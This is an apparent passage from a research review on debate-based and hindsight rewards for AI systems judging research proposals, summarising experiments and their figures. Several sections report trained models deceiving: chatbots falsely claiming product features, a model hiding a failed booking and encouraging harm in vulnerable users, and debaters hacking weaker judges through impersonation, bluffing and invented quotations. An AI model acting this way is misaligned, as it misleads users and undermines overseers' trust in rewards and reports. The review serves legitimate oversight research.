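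The same post accepts that AI needs signals from what actually happened, but argues that experience is broader than reward and that people learn much from each other through language. When a project fails, the outcome reward is 0 whether the hypothesis was false or a freezer broke, while a two-page report would give the reason. Sutton partly agrees. He told Patel that reward is a small part of what an agent learns from, and that the agent should also use everything it observes to build a model of what its actions cause.

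### Foresight and hindsight value

The Princeton argument is about persuasion. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, start from the ordinary practice of asking people to rate a conversation with an AI as soon as it ends. Often the conversation matters because of what the person does next, such as buying a television. The person's *utility* is the total reward from that later period:

$$U=\sum_{t=k}^{k+N}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)$$

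The conversation ends at time $k$, and $N$ is the number of later steps that count. At each step $t$, the world is in state $s_t$ and the person takes action $a_t$.

Let $z$ be the person's state of mind after the conversation, and let $EU(s,z)$ be the average utility that someone in state of mind $z$ will get if the world is really in state $s$. A person who rates the conversation immediately doesn't know $s$ and has to rely on a belief about it, $b(s\mid z)$. The rating then reflects the *foresight value*:

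$$\overrightarrow{V}(z)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(\cdot\mid z)}\bigl[EU(s,z)\bigr]$$

The *hindsight value* takes the state of the world from another source, a simulator with its own information $z^W$:

$$\overleftarrow{V}(z)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P^W(\cdot\mid z^W)}\bigl[EU(s,z)\bigr]$$

The AI's words affect $z$ in both formulas because they affect what the person decides to buy. In the foresight value, they also affect the person's belief about whether the purchase will turn out well, so an AI can raise that value by making the person too optimistic. This doesn't work on the hindsight value as long as $z^W$ leaves out what the AI said.

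For example, suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, but the product description doesn't mention resolution. Thirty percent of similar sets have 8K. A suitable television is worth +1 to the customer, an unsuitable one −1, and no purchase 0. The customer doesn't buy the set if the chatbot is honest, but becomes 90% confident and buys it if the chatbot claims it has 8K.

| The chatbot's answer | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
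|---|---|---|
| "The description doesn't say" | 0 | 0 |
| "Yes, it has 8K" | 0.9 − 0.1 = +0.8 | 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 |

Immediate ratings reward the false claim, while hindsight ratings reward the honest answer.

### Why simulated consequences can be enough

Liang and colleagues simulate the consequences of advice, because waiting for real customers to regret their purchases would be slow and deliberately exposing people to bad advice would be unethical. A language model plays the customer and makes a decision, a world model generates what happens next, and the evaluator sees the outcome before giving a rating. The world model can be the same AI being trained, as long as its prompt leaves out the conversation.

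The simulator doesn't have to be perfect. If it put the chance of 8K at 40% instead of 30%, the false claim would have a hindsight value of −0.2, and training would still favor honesty. But at 60% the value would be +0.2, and training would reward the lie. Although persuasion can't cause errors in the simulator, the chatbot can learn to recommend whatever the simulator already overrates.

Liang and colleagues also prove a result about how long the evaluator needs to look ahead. If rewards lie between $\underline r$ and $\bar r$, stopping after $N$ steps changes the difference in utility between two policies by at most

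$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar r-\underline r)}{1-\gamma}$$

This error shrinks quickly as $N$ grows. With monthly steps and $\gamma=0.9$, it is at most 66% of the largest possible difference after three months and 14% after 18 months. The proof covers only consequences after the evaluator stops looking, not mistakes in the simulation.

### Experiments with shoppers, diners and students

Liang and colleagues trained chatbots to advise online shoppers, people choosing a restaurant and students choosing a course. Each conversation involved three options, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot could see all the details, some of which were marked as unspecified, but the user had to ask for them. A user who chose nothing got a utility of 0, and one whose choice lacked a required feature got −1. Otherwise the utility was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price the user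 paid.

The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small open models from Meta. Llama-3.1-70B played the users, simulated the outcomes and chose the better of two conversations. Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 of these comparisons for each setting to use in training. The model made some comparisons immediately after the conversations and others after *partial hindsight*, in which the user learned how the chosen option had turned out but nothing about the other options.

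Immediate feedback trained the chatbots to make false claims. When none of three televisions had 8K resolution, a chatbot trained on immediate feedback told the customer that two did, while the version trained with hindsight said that none did. The following results are for Llama-2-7B in the shop, where both measures run from −1 to 1. PPO trains on fresh conversations, and DPO on a fixed set of comparisons.

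| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, simulated hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO, hindsight from the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, simulated hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

The small model simulated outcomes less accurately than the large one but still removed most of the harm. Under immediate feedback, PPO did more damage than DPO, which is a bad sign for training debaters hard on verdicts with a similar method.

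Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people recruited online. Each person used one version in one of ten shopping scenarios, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then found out whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The researchers used those choices to calculate the regret rate.

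| | Immediate feedback | Simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots about equally until they saw the outcome. Immediate ratings were also more informative for the chatbot trained with hindsight. They correlated with true utility, while immediate ratings of the other chatbot showed no significant correlation. If the same happened in debate, training on outcomes would also make the judge's verdicts more trustworthy.

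The experiment was fairly artificial, since the chatbots' replies were written in advance, sessions took about five minutes, and the outcome was a message on a screen. The simulated customers seem realistic enough for this purpose, because in a separate test the large model preferred the same shop as a majority of 30 people in all ten scenarios.

Hindsight training also failed in one case where a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, one at $950 and the other at $770, but the chatbot said only the $950 model was suitable. The customer bought it, found that it had the right racks, and never learned about the cheaper one. Partial hindsight can't penalise a chatbot for hiding a better option that the user never discovers.

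### When the first consequences mislead

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) provides separate evidence against immediate ratings. A small Llama model trained on feedback from simulated users learned to say that a booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed out of the user's sight. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage harmful behaviour in users who would reward it for doing so. It did this even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, and it behaved well with the rest. A debater facing a panel of judges might similarly learn which of them it can mislead, and averaging their verdicts could hide this.

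One of their settings shows that seeing some consequences isn't always enough. Users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and those who tried it had a good experience at first and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the dangers so that more users would try it. Williams and colleagues call this setting unrealistic, but research has a similar problem with early results. Debaters rewarded after three months would learn to favour projects that produce an exciting pilot, including those whose results later fail to replicate.

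### From shopping to research

A funding verdict is a foresight rating, so it can reward overstated evidence in the same way. How much the proposer gains from overstating depends on the critic, and the chatbot experiments had no critic. A rival shop assistant who pointed out that the description never mentioned 8K would have prevented many bad purchases.

Simulated hindsight is harder to apply to research. In the shop, the simulator could look up the features in a table that the chatbot hadn't written. No such table exists for research results, so the simulator would have to predict them. If it can't distinguish good proposals from weak ones in the running example, it will give every proposal the average 15% chance of success, and any differences in reward between proposals will be random.

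Keeping the simulator independent also has a bigger drawback in research. It mustn't read the debate, but the debate may contain the best available evidence about the project, such as a flaw that the critic found in the method. The proposal is also a problem because the proposer wrote it. A laboratory could ask somebody else to check the claims and write a neutral summary for the simulator, although this adds another evaluator who can make mistakes. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture complicated processes with many stages.

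Sutton would probably reject simulated hindsight for research. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), he and Javed, his co-founder at Oak Lab, call synthetic data "a big mistake" because the world is far more complex than any simulator. A year earlier, Silver and Sutton were less strict and counted measurements from a materials simulator as grounded rewards. The two positions may be closer than they look, since the physics of stretching a metal bar is much better understood than what makes a research programme succeed.

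Using real outcomes removes the need for the simulator but creates other problems. In the running example, one result is weak evidence of whether funding the project was wise, whereas a customer can tell at once whether a television has 8K resolution. Like the dishwasher customer, the laboratory also never sees how the rejected options would have turned out, so a debater can steer it from an excellent project to a decent one and still get a good outcome reward. Rewarding later results also restores the incentive for multi-step reward hacking that MONA removes.

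A debater can also distort hindsight if it, or a copy of it, writes the final report. The evaluator then learns about the outcome from a party with a stake in it, much like the user whose booking had failed. The hindsight argument therefore depends on evidence that the debaters don't control, such as raw data or a replication by another team. Short machine-learning experiments come closest to meeting this condition, because a laboratory can rerun them itself in a few GPU-hours.

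## Does the judge stay accurate when debaters are trained to win?

The case for verdict rewards depends on the critic exposing a proposer's false or overstated claims. But training also rewards the critic for winning, so the critic may learn to mislead the judge too.

Several groups have tested how accurately judges decide debates about mathematics, programming, puzzles and factual questions with known answers, but none used research decisions. In early work, Arnesen and colleagues found that training the debaters raised a judge's accuracy by four percentage points on questions about stories that the judge could read only through the debaters' quotations.

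### Training with and without a critic

Kenton and colleagues ran the most direct test. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. On its own, the judge solved about 67% of the held-out problems. The trained model started slightly below that and soon passed it, so for most of the training a weaker system was judging a stronger one.

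They compared training without a critic, training with one critique, and training with a critique followed by the proposer's rebuttal. They also trained a model directly on the answer key, which shows roughly how well it could do with a perfect judge. The main results, on new problems, were:

| Source of the reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge, after one critique | 4 | 74.7% |
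| Answer key | 1 | 77.3% |

Adding a critic closed about 45% of the gap between the ordinary judge and the answer key:

$$\frac{74.74-72.63}{77.30-72.63}\approx 0.45$$

This percentage is uncertain because the top of the gap comes from a single run. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.9%, but they say this is overconfident. Their calculation treats attempts at the same problem as independent, although the problem's difficulty affects all of them.

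The difference after the peak matters more. Without a critic, accuracy soon started to fall while the reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy peaked later, about 40% of the way through training, and then stayed close to that level. A developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy peaks, so a method that stays accurate is much safer than one that has to be stopped in time.

### How a judge that never changes gets worse

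The judge itself did not change during training. It became less accurate because the proposer learned to write wrong solutions that it accepted. To track this, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how closely the judge's verdicts follow the answer key:

$$\text{MCC}=\frac{b-ac}{\sqrt{a(1-a)\,c(1-c)}}$$

Here $a$ is the share of solutions that the judge accepts, $c$ is the share that are correct, and $b$ is the share that are both. A perfect judge scores 1. If the verdicts were unrelated to whether the solutions are correct, $b$ would on average equal $ac$, and the judge would score 0.

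Suppose, with invented numbers, that a proposer solves 70 of 100 problems both early and late in training, but gets better at persuading the judge:

| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions accepted | 63 of 70 | 69 of 70 |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 6 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Average reward | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| MCC | 0.69 | 0.33 |

The reward rises by a third although the proposer does not get better at mathematics. Someone watching only the reward would think the training was going well.

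Something like this happened in the runs without a critic. The proposer began to use authoritative language, skip steps and write comments as if it were another participant in the debate. About 90% of its solutions included such comments by 30% of the way through training. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from around 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With a critic, the impersonation did not develop, and the judge kept working through the solutions step by step. The proposer still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. Kenton and colleagues don't know exactly why the critic had this effect.

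The critic did not become honest. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was right, but later it rarely did, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. It found some real gaps in the proposer's reasoning but also quibbled about the wording of problems. In their blog post, Kenton and colleagues accept that the critic may lie, because they keep only the proposer's first answer after training. They compare the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney, but were disappointed by how often it resorted to writing in capital letters and demanding a particular verdict.

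Training could also override instructions to mislead. In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues told the proposer to give wrong answers. It did so at first, but with training it reached about the same peak accuracy as a proposer with normal instructions. They suspect that solving the problem was an easier way to win. They call this a relatively mild test, because a model that has learned to deceive may be harder to correct than one following a prompt.

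### Weaker judges and longer critiques

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words. It could no longer solve most problems on its own and had to rely on the debate. Its verdicts deteriorated fastest without a critic, more slowly with a critique, and most slowly when the proposer could also reply. With the reply, the proposer's accuracy almost matched the level it had reached with the normal judge and a single critique.

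This is some of the best evidence that debate can compensate for a weak judge, but the debates were unpleasant to read. The critic mostly bluffed, sometimes with invented quotations, and the proposer answered with accusations and emphatic formatting. The additional reply had brought no benefit with the normal judge.

All these results also depended on keeping the critiques short. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critiques became much longer, the critic won almost every debate, and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. The judge tended to trust longer criticism. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by penalising critiques over a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. The critic's private reasoning had no length limit.

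They concluded that, with current models and protocols, "hacking the judge is the default outcome from training with debate" unless developers restrict the players. Restricting them has a drawback, because a critic limited to 150 words may be unable to explain a subtle error. At 150 words, the critic was already more aggressive than at lower limits, although the proposer's accuracy remained stable.

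Another test suggests that the critic could recognize correct solutions better than it could convince the judge. Kenton and colleagues trained the critic with the answer key while keeping the proposer fixed. It learned to label solutions as right or wrong well when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the right verdict. The judge may have been too hard to sway, or its votes too noisy to learn from.

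### Better proposals from worse verdicts

Kenton and colleagues compare their findings with a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker judge. The proposer's solutions became more accurate there too, but the critic learned to make harsh, spurious objections, and the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions.

Kenton and colleagues think the difference comes partly from the difficulty of the task. The other team's model could already solve most of its problems and judge most solutions, which they suspect is why the team limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. Their own model had more to learn as both proposer and critic. Their word limits probably mattered too, since their critic also dominated the game without those limits.

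A proposer can improve while its judge gets worse because a policy gradient compares each reward with the average. If the critic makes every proposal less likely to win, the average falls too, and the better proposals can still earn above-average rewards.

In the running example, the judge endorses 70% of good proposals and 30% of weak ones. Suppose the critic learns objections that reduce these rates to 30% and 10%:

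| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Good proposals endorsed | 70% | 30% |
| Weak proposals endorsed | 30% | 10% |
| Multiplier for good proposals | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| Multiplier for weak proposals | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Correct verdicts | 70% | 60% |

Training still pushes the proposer towards good proposals, but only half as strongly. The verdicts are also worse, and a laboratory that used them to choose projects would now fund 15 of every 50 good proposals instead of 35.

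A laboratory that will use the trained proposer without a debate, as Kenton and colleagues intend, can tolerate a critic that misleads the judge, provided good proposals keep an advantage. But if it wants to decide funding by debate, it needs accurate verdicts, and the experiment by Wells and colleagues gives it reason to doubt that it will get them.

Good proposals could also lose their advantage over weak ones. If the critic wins every debate, all the multipliers are zero and the proposer learns nothing from them, which may be part of what went wrong in the runs without word limits. It would be worse if the critic's objections led the judge to reject good proposals more often than weak ones. This might happen with ambitious research, because it gives a critic more to attack. If the judge endorsed 10% of good proposals and 20% of weak ones, training would push the proposer towards weak research.

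### Does the critic need training?

An untrained critic can't learn new ways to mislead the judge, so using one would be a simple fix if it worked. The evidence on whether it works conflicts. Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that an untrained critic did no better than having no critic, and sometimes worse, and concluded that the critic has to learn alongside the proposer.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group working on scalable oversight, found no clear benefit from a stronger critic. It imitated training by choosing among many outputs from an existing model. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of every solution, and a weaker model judged each combination. If $N$ solutions are ranked from worst to best by the judge's score, choosing the best of $n$ random draws selects the solution with rank $k$ with probability

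$$P(k)=\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^n-\left(\frac{k-1}{N}\right)^n$$

With $N=50$ and $n=10$, the judge's favourite solution has an 18% chance of being selected, compared with 2% if the choice were random. Raising $n$ therefore has some of the effect of training the proposer harder. Arcadia Alignment applied the same rule to the critic, except that it favoured the critiques that hurt the proposer most.

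On programming problems, when there was no critic, selecting the proposer's outputs more strongly for the judge's approval made the proposer win more often but lowered its accuracy. Adding a critic removed this effect. It made little difference whether the critique was chosen at random or for its effect on the judge. Adding a rebuttal further increased accuracy on programming problems and visual puzzles, but reduced it on formal proofs.

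The main experiment covered only 28 questions, so it could easily have missed a small benefit from a better critic. It also involved only selecting from text the model could already write. Reinforcement learning can find a trick that works on thousands of problems and train the model to use it routinely, and an untrained critic may be unable to counter it. This could explain why Kenton and colleagues needed a trained critic, but neither result is strong enough to settle the question.

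Better rules don't guarantee better training either. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) tested a protocol in which a prover breaks a claim into parts and an estimator gives the probability that each part is true. The prover then continues with the part whose probability seems most wrong. In theory, honest play wins under certain assumptions. In training, the models exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into arguments that conveyed nothing useful. The models had only about a billion parameters, so this is weak evidence about larger ones, but it shows that training can miss a strategy that wins in theory.

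### When an AI judge benefits from a critic

Elasky and colleagues looked more closely at how a judge uses criticism. They tested five pairs of models on programming problems and visual logic puzzles, with the stronger model debating and the weaker one judging. For comparison, the proposer also argued its case without a critic. None of the models were trained to debate.

A critic raised the judge's macro-F1 score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairs and made no difference in the other two. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to recognising correct and wrong answers. The judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers without rejecting noticeably more correct ones. The gain therefore doesn't seem to come entirely from judges no longer agreeing with nearly everything, which can raise macro-F1 even if a judge is no better at telling right from wrong.

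In the pairs that benefited, the critic was better than the unaided judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking once the critic had spoken. One of these judges, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, verified answers in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic and 16–31% with one. With a critic, it tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead.

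Elasky and colleagues suggest testing for both conditions before using debate to produce rewards. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. The experiment also can't show which condition matters more, because in every pair either both held or both failed.

These critics also differ from trained ones in an important way. Elasky and colleagues allowed the critic to agree with the proposer, and the judges in the successful pairs ended up about as accurate as their critics, so much of the benefit may have come from learning whether the critic agreed. After Kenton and colleagues' training, the critic almost always disagreed, so its disagreement gave the judge very little information, and the judge had to work out whether the objection itself was sound.

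### People and AI models as judges

Human judges may use debates differently from AI judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people and AI models chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technological development, once before reading a debate and once after. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement, in three turns of up to 100 words.

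The experiments involved 507 people in total, spread over several formats. The table shows how often judges working alone chose the true statement:

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The improvements for people and GPT-5.2 were statistically significant, as was the decline for Gemma, a small open model from Google. The decline for Claude Sonnet 4 was not significant, and three other commercial models showed no clear change. People who heard from only one AI adviser did not improve, which suggests that hearing from an opposing adviser mattered.

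The human result is less impressive than it looks. People started below the 50% expected from guessing, partly because the experiment deliberately included many who held a false belief about the topic. The percentages are based on 92 people, and a group that size guessing at random would get at least 57.6% right about 9% of the time. The debate clearly made people's judgments more accurate, but they were still not reliable.

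People weren't better judges overall either. After the debate, GPT-5.2 was right far more often than they were, probably because it already knew many of the facts. A debate can help a judge more when it supplies facts the judge doesn't know.

Carro and colleagues also tested panels of judges. When groups of people voted after the debate, with confident members' votes counting more, their accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Panels of AI models did not benefit significantly from the debate, and panels of seven did no better than panels of three. In panels of copies of one model, outnumbered members gave in more often when they were right than when they were wrong. In panels of different models, outnumbered members gave in more often when they were wrong, though the difference was clear only with seven members.

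This matters for verdict rewards because Kenton and colleagues' reward is the average of eight votes from one model. Averaging makes the reward less random, but all eight votes are likely to share any weakness the model has. A more varied panel might help, as long as the debaters don't learn to mislead every member. Carro and colleagues did not train the debaters against their judges, so their experiments can't show how long any advantage would last.

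### From mathematics to research strategy

The successful debate training in mathematics still needed an answer key during development. Kenton and colleagues never gave the key to the judge, but they used it to find that accuracy was collapsing without word limits and that the limits worked. Without a key, someone developing debates about research strategy would see only that the critic was winning more often. That could mean the critic was cheating or most of the proposals were bad.

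For tasks without an answer key, Kenton and colleagues suggest checking the results with a more powerful AI judge that is kept out of training. This could reveal tricks that fool only the weaker judge, but it would miss errors that both judges make, such as overrating a fashionable method that turns out not to work. A laboratory could also use measured outcomes to decide when to stop training, though for most research it would have to wait for those outcomes.

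The test Elasky and colleagues recommend has the same problem. To check whether the critic is better than the judge at recognising weak research, a laboratory needs to know which proposals were weak. It could use old proposals with known results, but a critic that assesses those well won't necessarily do so for a new kind of project.

The judge also has fewer ways to check a research argument. A mathematical solution contains everything needed to find an error, and a capable judge can solve the problem again, but no judge can work out the result of an 18-month experiment from the proposal alone. This limitation makes the judge similar to the weakened judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiments, whose verdicts deteriorated faster and who also needed the proposer's rebuttal. Even that judge had an easier task, because it could often check a false claim about a line of mathematics against the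 line itself.

A critic of research can mislead the judge without lying. In the running example, four out of five good proposals fail, so "this will probably fail" is true of good proposals as well as weak ones and doesn't help the judge choose between them. Most proposals also have a small sample, an untested assumption or a cheaper alternative that a critic can mention honestly. One real error can show that a mathematical answer is wrong, but the judge of a research proposal has to decide how much each weakness matters, and the critic gets more reward if it makes them all sound fatal.

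Short critiques may be a bigger handicap here too. A critic can identify a wrong step in a calculation in 50 words, but may need several pages to explain why an experiment can't distinguish between two theories. Removing the length limit would give the critic room for that explanation, but also for the kind of verbosity that defeated the judge in mathematics.

Having little training data is a further problem. Kenton and colleagues repeated their experiment without a critic on only a fifth of the training problems and found that the dynamics, including reward hacking, sped up. They compared this with training on the answer key and concluded that skill at persuading the judge carries over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. A judge's weaknesses are much the same across problems, while each problem may need different mathematics. Research proposals are likely to differ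 even more, and a laboratory has fewer of them, so its debaters might learn to persuade the judge long before they learn which research is worth doing.

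## How well do judgments of a research proposal predict its results?

A judge who resists every attempt at persuasion can still be wrong about research. Several groups have measured how often judgments of research ideas are wrong by comparing them with later results. None of these studies involved debate, and all of them are about AI research, where experiments are cheap enough to run in large numbers.

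### The same ideas before and after the work

In the most direct test, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers carried out ideas that expert reviewers had already scored. The ideas were for new ways of prompting language models. Some came from human experts and some from an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the reviewers had preferred the AI's ideas before they were carried out. The researchers chose topics they knew and were then randomly assigned one idea each. Nineteen got a human idea and 24 got an AI idea.

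The researchers had three months and spent an average of 103 hours each. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method, and they wrote up their results as short papers. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code without knowing where the ideas had come from. Scores run from 1 to 10:

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
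|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

On effectiveness, the AI ideas lost 1.9 points and the human ideas 0.05. The AI ideas fell significantly further on all four measures.

The AI ideas also finished below the human ideas on all four measures, but this reversal may be due to chance. None of the final differences is statistically significant if each idea counts once. Most become significant if every review counts separately, but four or five reviews of one project are not independent evidence about AI ideas in general.

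The first scores were also poor predictors of which ideas within each group would do well. The correlation between expected and final effectiveness was 0.17 for AI ideas and 0.02 for human ones. For excitement about AI ideas it was −0.32, so proposals that first seemed more exciting tended to end up with lower excitement scores. These figures are imprecise because, with only 24 ideas, a measured correlation of 0.17 is compatible with a true one from about −0.25 to 0.54.

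If a developer had used these scores as rewards, the scores given before the experiments would have trained a proposer to imitate the AI agent. Suppose the proposer writes ideas in the AI's style and in the human style equally often. Using the effectiveness scores, the verdict reward gives AI-style ideas a multiplier of about +0.6 and human-style ideas about −0.6. After the experiments, the multipliers are about −0.3 and +0.3. Even if the two styles are equally good, the verdict reward would have strongly favored the AI's style because of a difference that disappeared when somebody ran the experiments.

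The final scores are also judgments, so this study compares judgments made before the results were known with judgments made afterward. The later reviewers could still be wrong about which projects would matter in five years.

### What the first reviewers had overlooked

Si and colleagues sorted the reviewers' comments by subject to learn why the scores had changed. Reviewers of the proposals often scored the idea on the assumption that the method would work. One wrote that a proposal would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, but that their success was very hard to predict. Reviewers of the finished projects almost always discussed how well the method had performed, and many gave low scores because it barely improved on something simpler.

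The experiments also drew reviewers' attention to weaknesses they could have noticed earlier. They complained about missing comparisons with established methods, unusual metrics, high computing costs and a lack of analysis. Hardly anyone had mentioned missing comparisons or costs when reading the proposals.

Reviewers had also given some AI ideas credit for work that was never done. Six of the ideas included evaluations by experts or native speakers, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. One reviewer had been excited about a proposal because native speakers would assess the output, and a later reviewer criticised the same project for having no human evaluation. But this explains little of the overall fall, since the AI group still lost 1.9 points on effectiveness without those six ideas.

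A critic in a debate could have pointed out several of these problems beforehand, such as a missing baseline, an unaffordable evaluation or, in one case, a proposed dataset that didn't exist. But it couldn't have shown that the method would fail to beat a simple prompt, so debate should help more with design faults than with wrong predictions of the result. It is unknown how much of the 1.9-point fall debate would have prevented.

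### Choosing the better of two ideas

Models can learn from past research to forecast results. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of methods that conference papers had compared on at least three benchmarks. A model was given descriptions of the two methods, without the results, and had to predict which one won on more of the benchmarks. The test contained 1,585 pairs, each with at least one method published after the main model's training data ended.

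OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was about 51% accurate without special training, and stronger reasoning models such as o3 did little better, even with a tool for finding related papers. Wen and colleagues then trained GPT-4.1 on the results of 6,000 older pairs, which raised its accuracy to 77%.

They describe the untrained models as no better than random guessing, which may be too harsh. Every model saw each pair twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and a pair counted as correct only if both answers were right. The score is therefore

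$$\text{accuracy}=c\times p$$

where $c$ is the share of pairs on which the model gives the same answer both times and $p$ is the share of those answers that are right. Independent coin tosses would score $0.5\times0.5=25\%$. A model that is consistent on 70% of pairs and right on 73% of those scores 51%, so it may know something about research. It would still be a poor judge, because its verdict often depends on which idea it reads first.

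Experts found the task hard too. Wen and colleagues asked 25 researchers in language processing to judge 45 difficult pairs from their own areas, with five people on each pair. The majority was right on 22 pairs (49%) and the trained system on 29 (64%). The best experts on each topic got 27 right in total, but this overstates expert accuracy because Wen and colleagues chose them by their scores on the same pairs. Unlike the system, the experts answered each pair only once, so they couldn't lose marks for inconsistency. With only 45 pairs, the system's lead is only suggestive.

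Individual experts agreed with their group's majority 75% of the time, only slightly more often than five people would by tossing coins (69%).

The system was also fairly hard to mislead with simple tricks. Its accuracy held up when Wen and colleagues attached the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas, and complicated mathematics swayed it less than it swayed the experts. But these tricks were fixed in advance, and a debater trained to win would keep searching for others. In the mathematics experiments, such training made judges less accurate.

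Predicting results may be easier for published papers than for real funding decisions, because many failed ideas are never published. Wen and colleagues therefore tested their system on unpublished projects from the execution study, pairing each new idea with the baseline it was supposed to beat. The system got 21 of 33 pairs right, or 64%. Consistent guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

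Such figures depend heavily on the test. Mule and colleagues' small model also reached 77% under the same two-order rule, beating OpenAI's much larger GPT-5, which got 61%. But its training and test ideas came from the same years and largely the same leaderboards. On newer results from other fields, such as speech synthesis and molecular chemistry, their best model scored 49% and GPT-5 46%. Both scores were well above the 25% expected from coin tosses, but a laboratory entering a new field shouldn't expect 77%.

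The 77% model was also less accurate on pairs with similar results, getting 71% of them right on the original test, compared with about 85% of pairs with larger differences. A laboratory choosing between proposals that have already passed a first selection will mostly be comparing ones that would produce similar results.

Information about the data can help an untrained model. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 18,438 pairs of machine learning solutions. Accuracy was 61.5% with a checked report describing the data.

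### Predicting the size of a result

In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict an experiment's score, which shows how much better they expect one idea to be than another, as well as which is better. AI models proposed and carried out 288 changes to working solutions for eight small machine learning problems. Five frontier models read the existing code, its score and the proposed change, and predicted the new score. Bansal and colleagues analysed 269 of the changes.

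Their measure was $R^2$, the share of variation that predictions and results have in common. It is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if they lie exactly on a line. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with 0.49, and Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, did worst, with 0.13. Opus 5.5 correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of ideas, and Kimi K3 for 69%. All five models underestimated large effects. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically predicted an improvement of about 1.2 standard deviations.

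An imperfect forecast can still help in choosing experiments. If predictions and results follow a normal distribution, the idea a model ranks highest will on average beat the average idea by $\sqrt{R^2}$ times as much as the best idea does. For Opus 5.5 this factor is $\sqrt{0.49}=0.7$, so a laboratory that could run only one experiment would get about 70% of the possible gain by running the model's top choice.

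The sample probably makes the predictors look better than they would on real proposals. Bansal and colleagues told the proposing models to make half of the ideas harmful but plausible, to get a wide spread of results, whereas a funding judge sees proposals that are all meant to succeed. But they ran each idea only once, so some of the predictors' errors may have been due to luck.

Records of earlier experiments improve these forecasts considerably. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* draws on 2,653 experiments in nine settings, from training small language models to making a finished model run faster. Claude Opus 5 predicted the results of new changes with and without records of past ones. Its predictions were scored by rank correlation, which is 1 when the predicted order of the results matches the real order and 0 when the two are unrelated.

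| Records given to the model | Without records | With records |
|---|---|---|
| From the same setting (five settings) | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| From other settings only (five settings) | 0.63 | 0.73 |

The two rows use different test experiments, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. Two standard statistical methods given the same records did worse than the language model in both cases.

In one example, the language model correctly predicted a harmful change that a statistical method based on similar past changes got wrong. Changes involving Muon, an optimiser (a rule for updating a model's parameters), had helped in several settings, so the statistical method predicted that a Muon variant would help in a setting called Nanochat. But Nanochat already used Muon, and the variant made its results worse by 0.036 on the study's measure of error. Even without any records, the language model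 had predicted that the results would get worse by 0.035.

Better forecasts improved the model's choice of experiments. When it chose three of 16, giving it records from other settings halved the average gain it lost by missing the best experiment. A laboratory could give its debate judge similar records, including failures, without training the judge.

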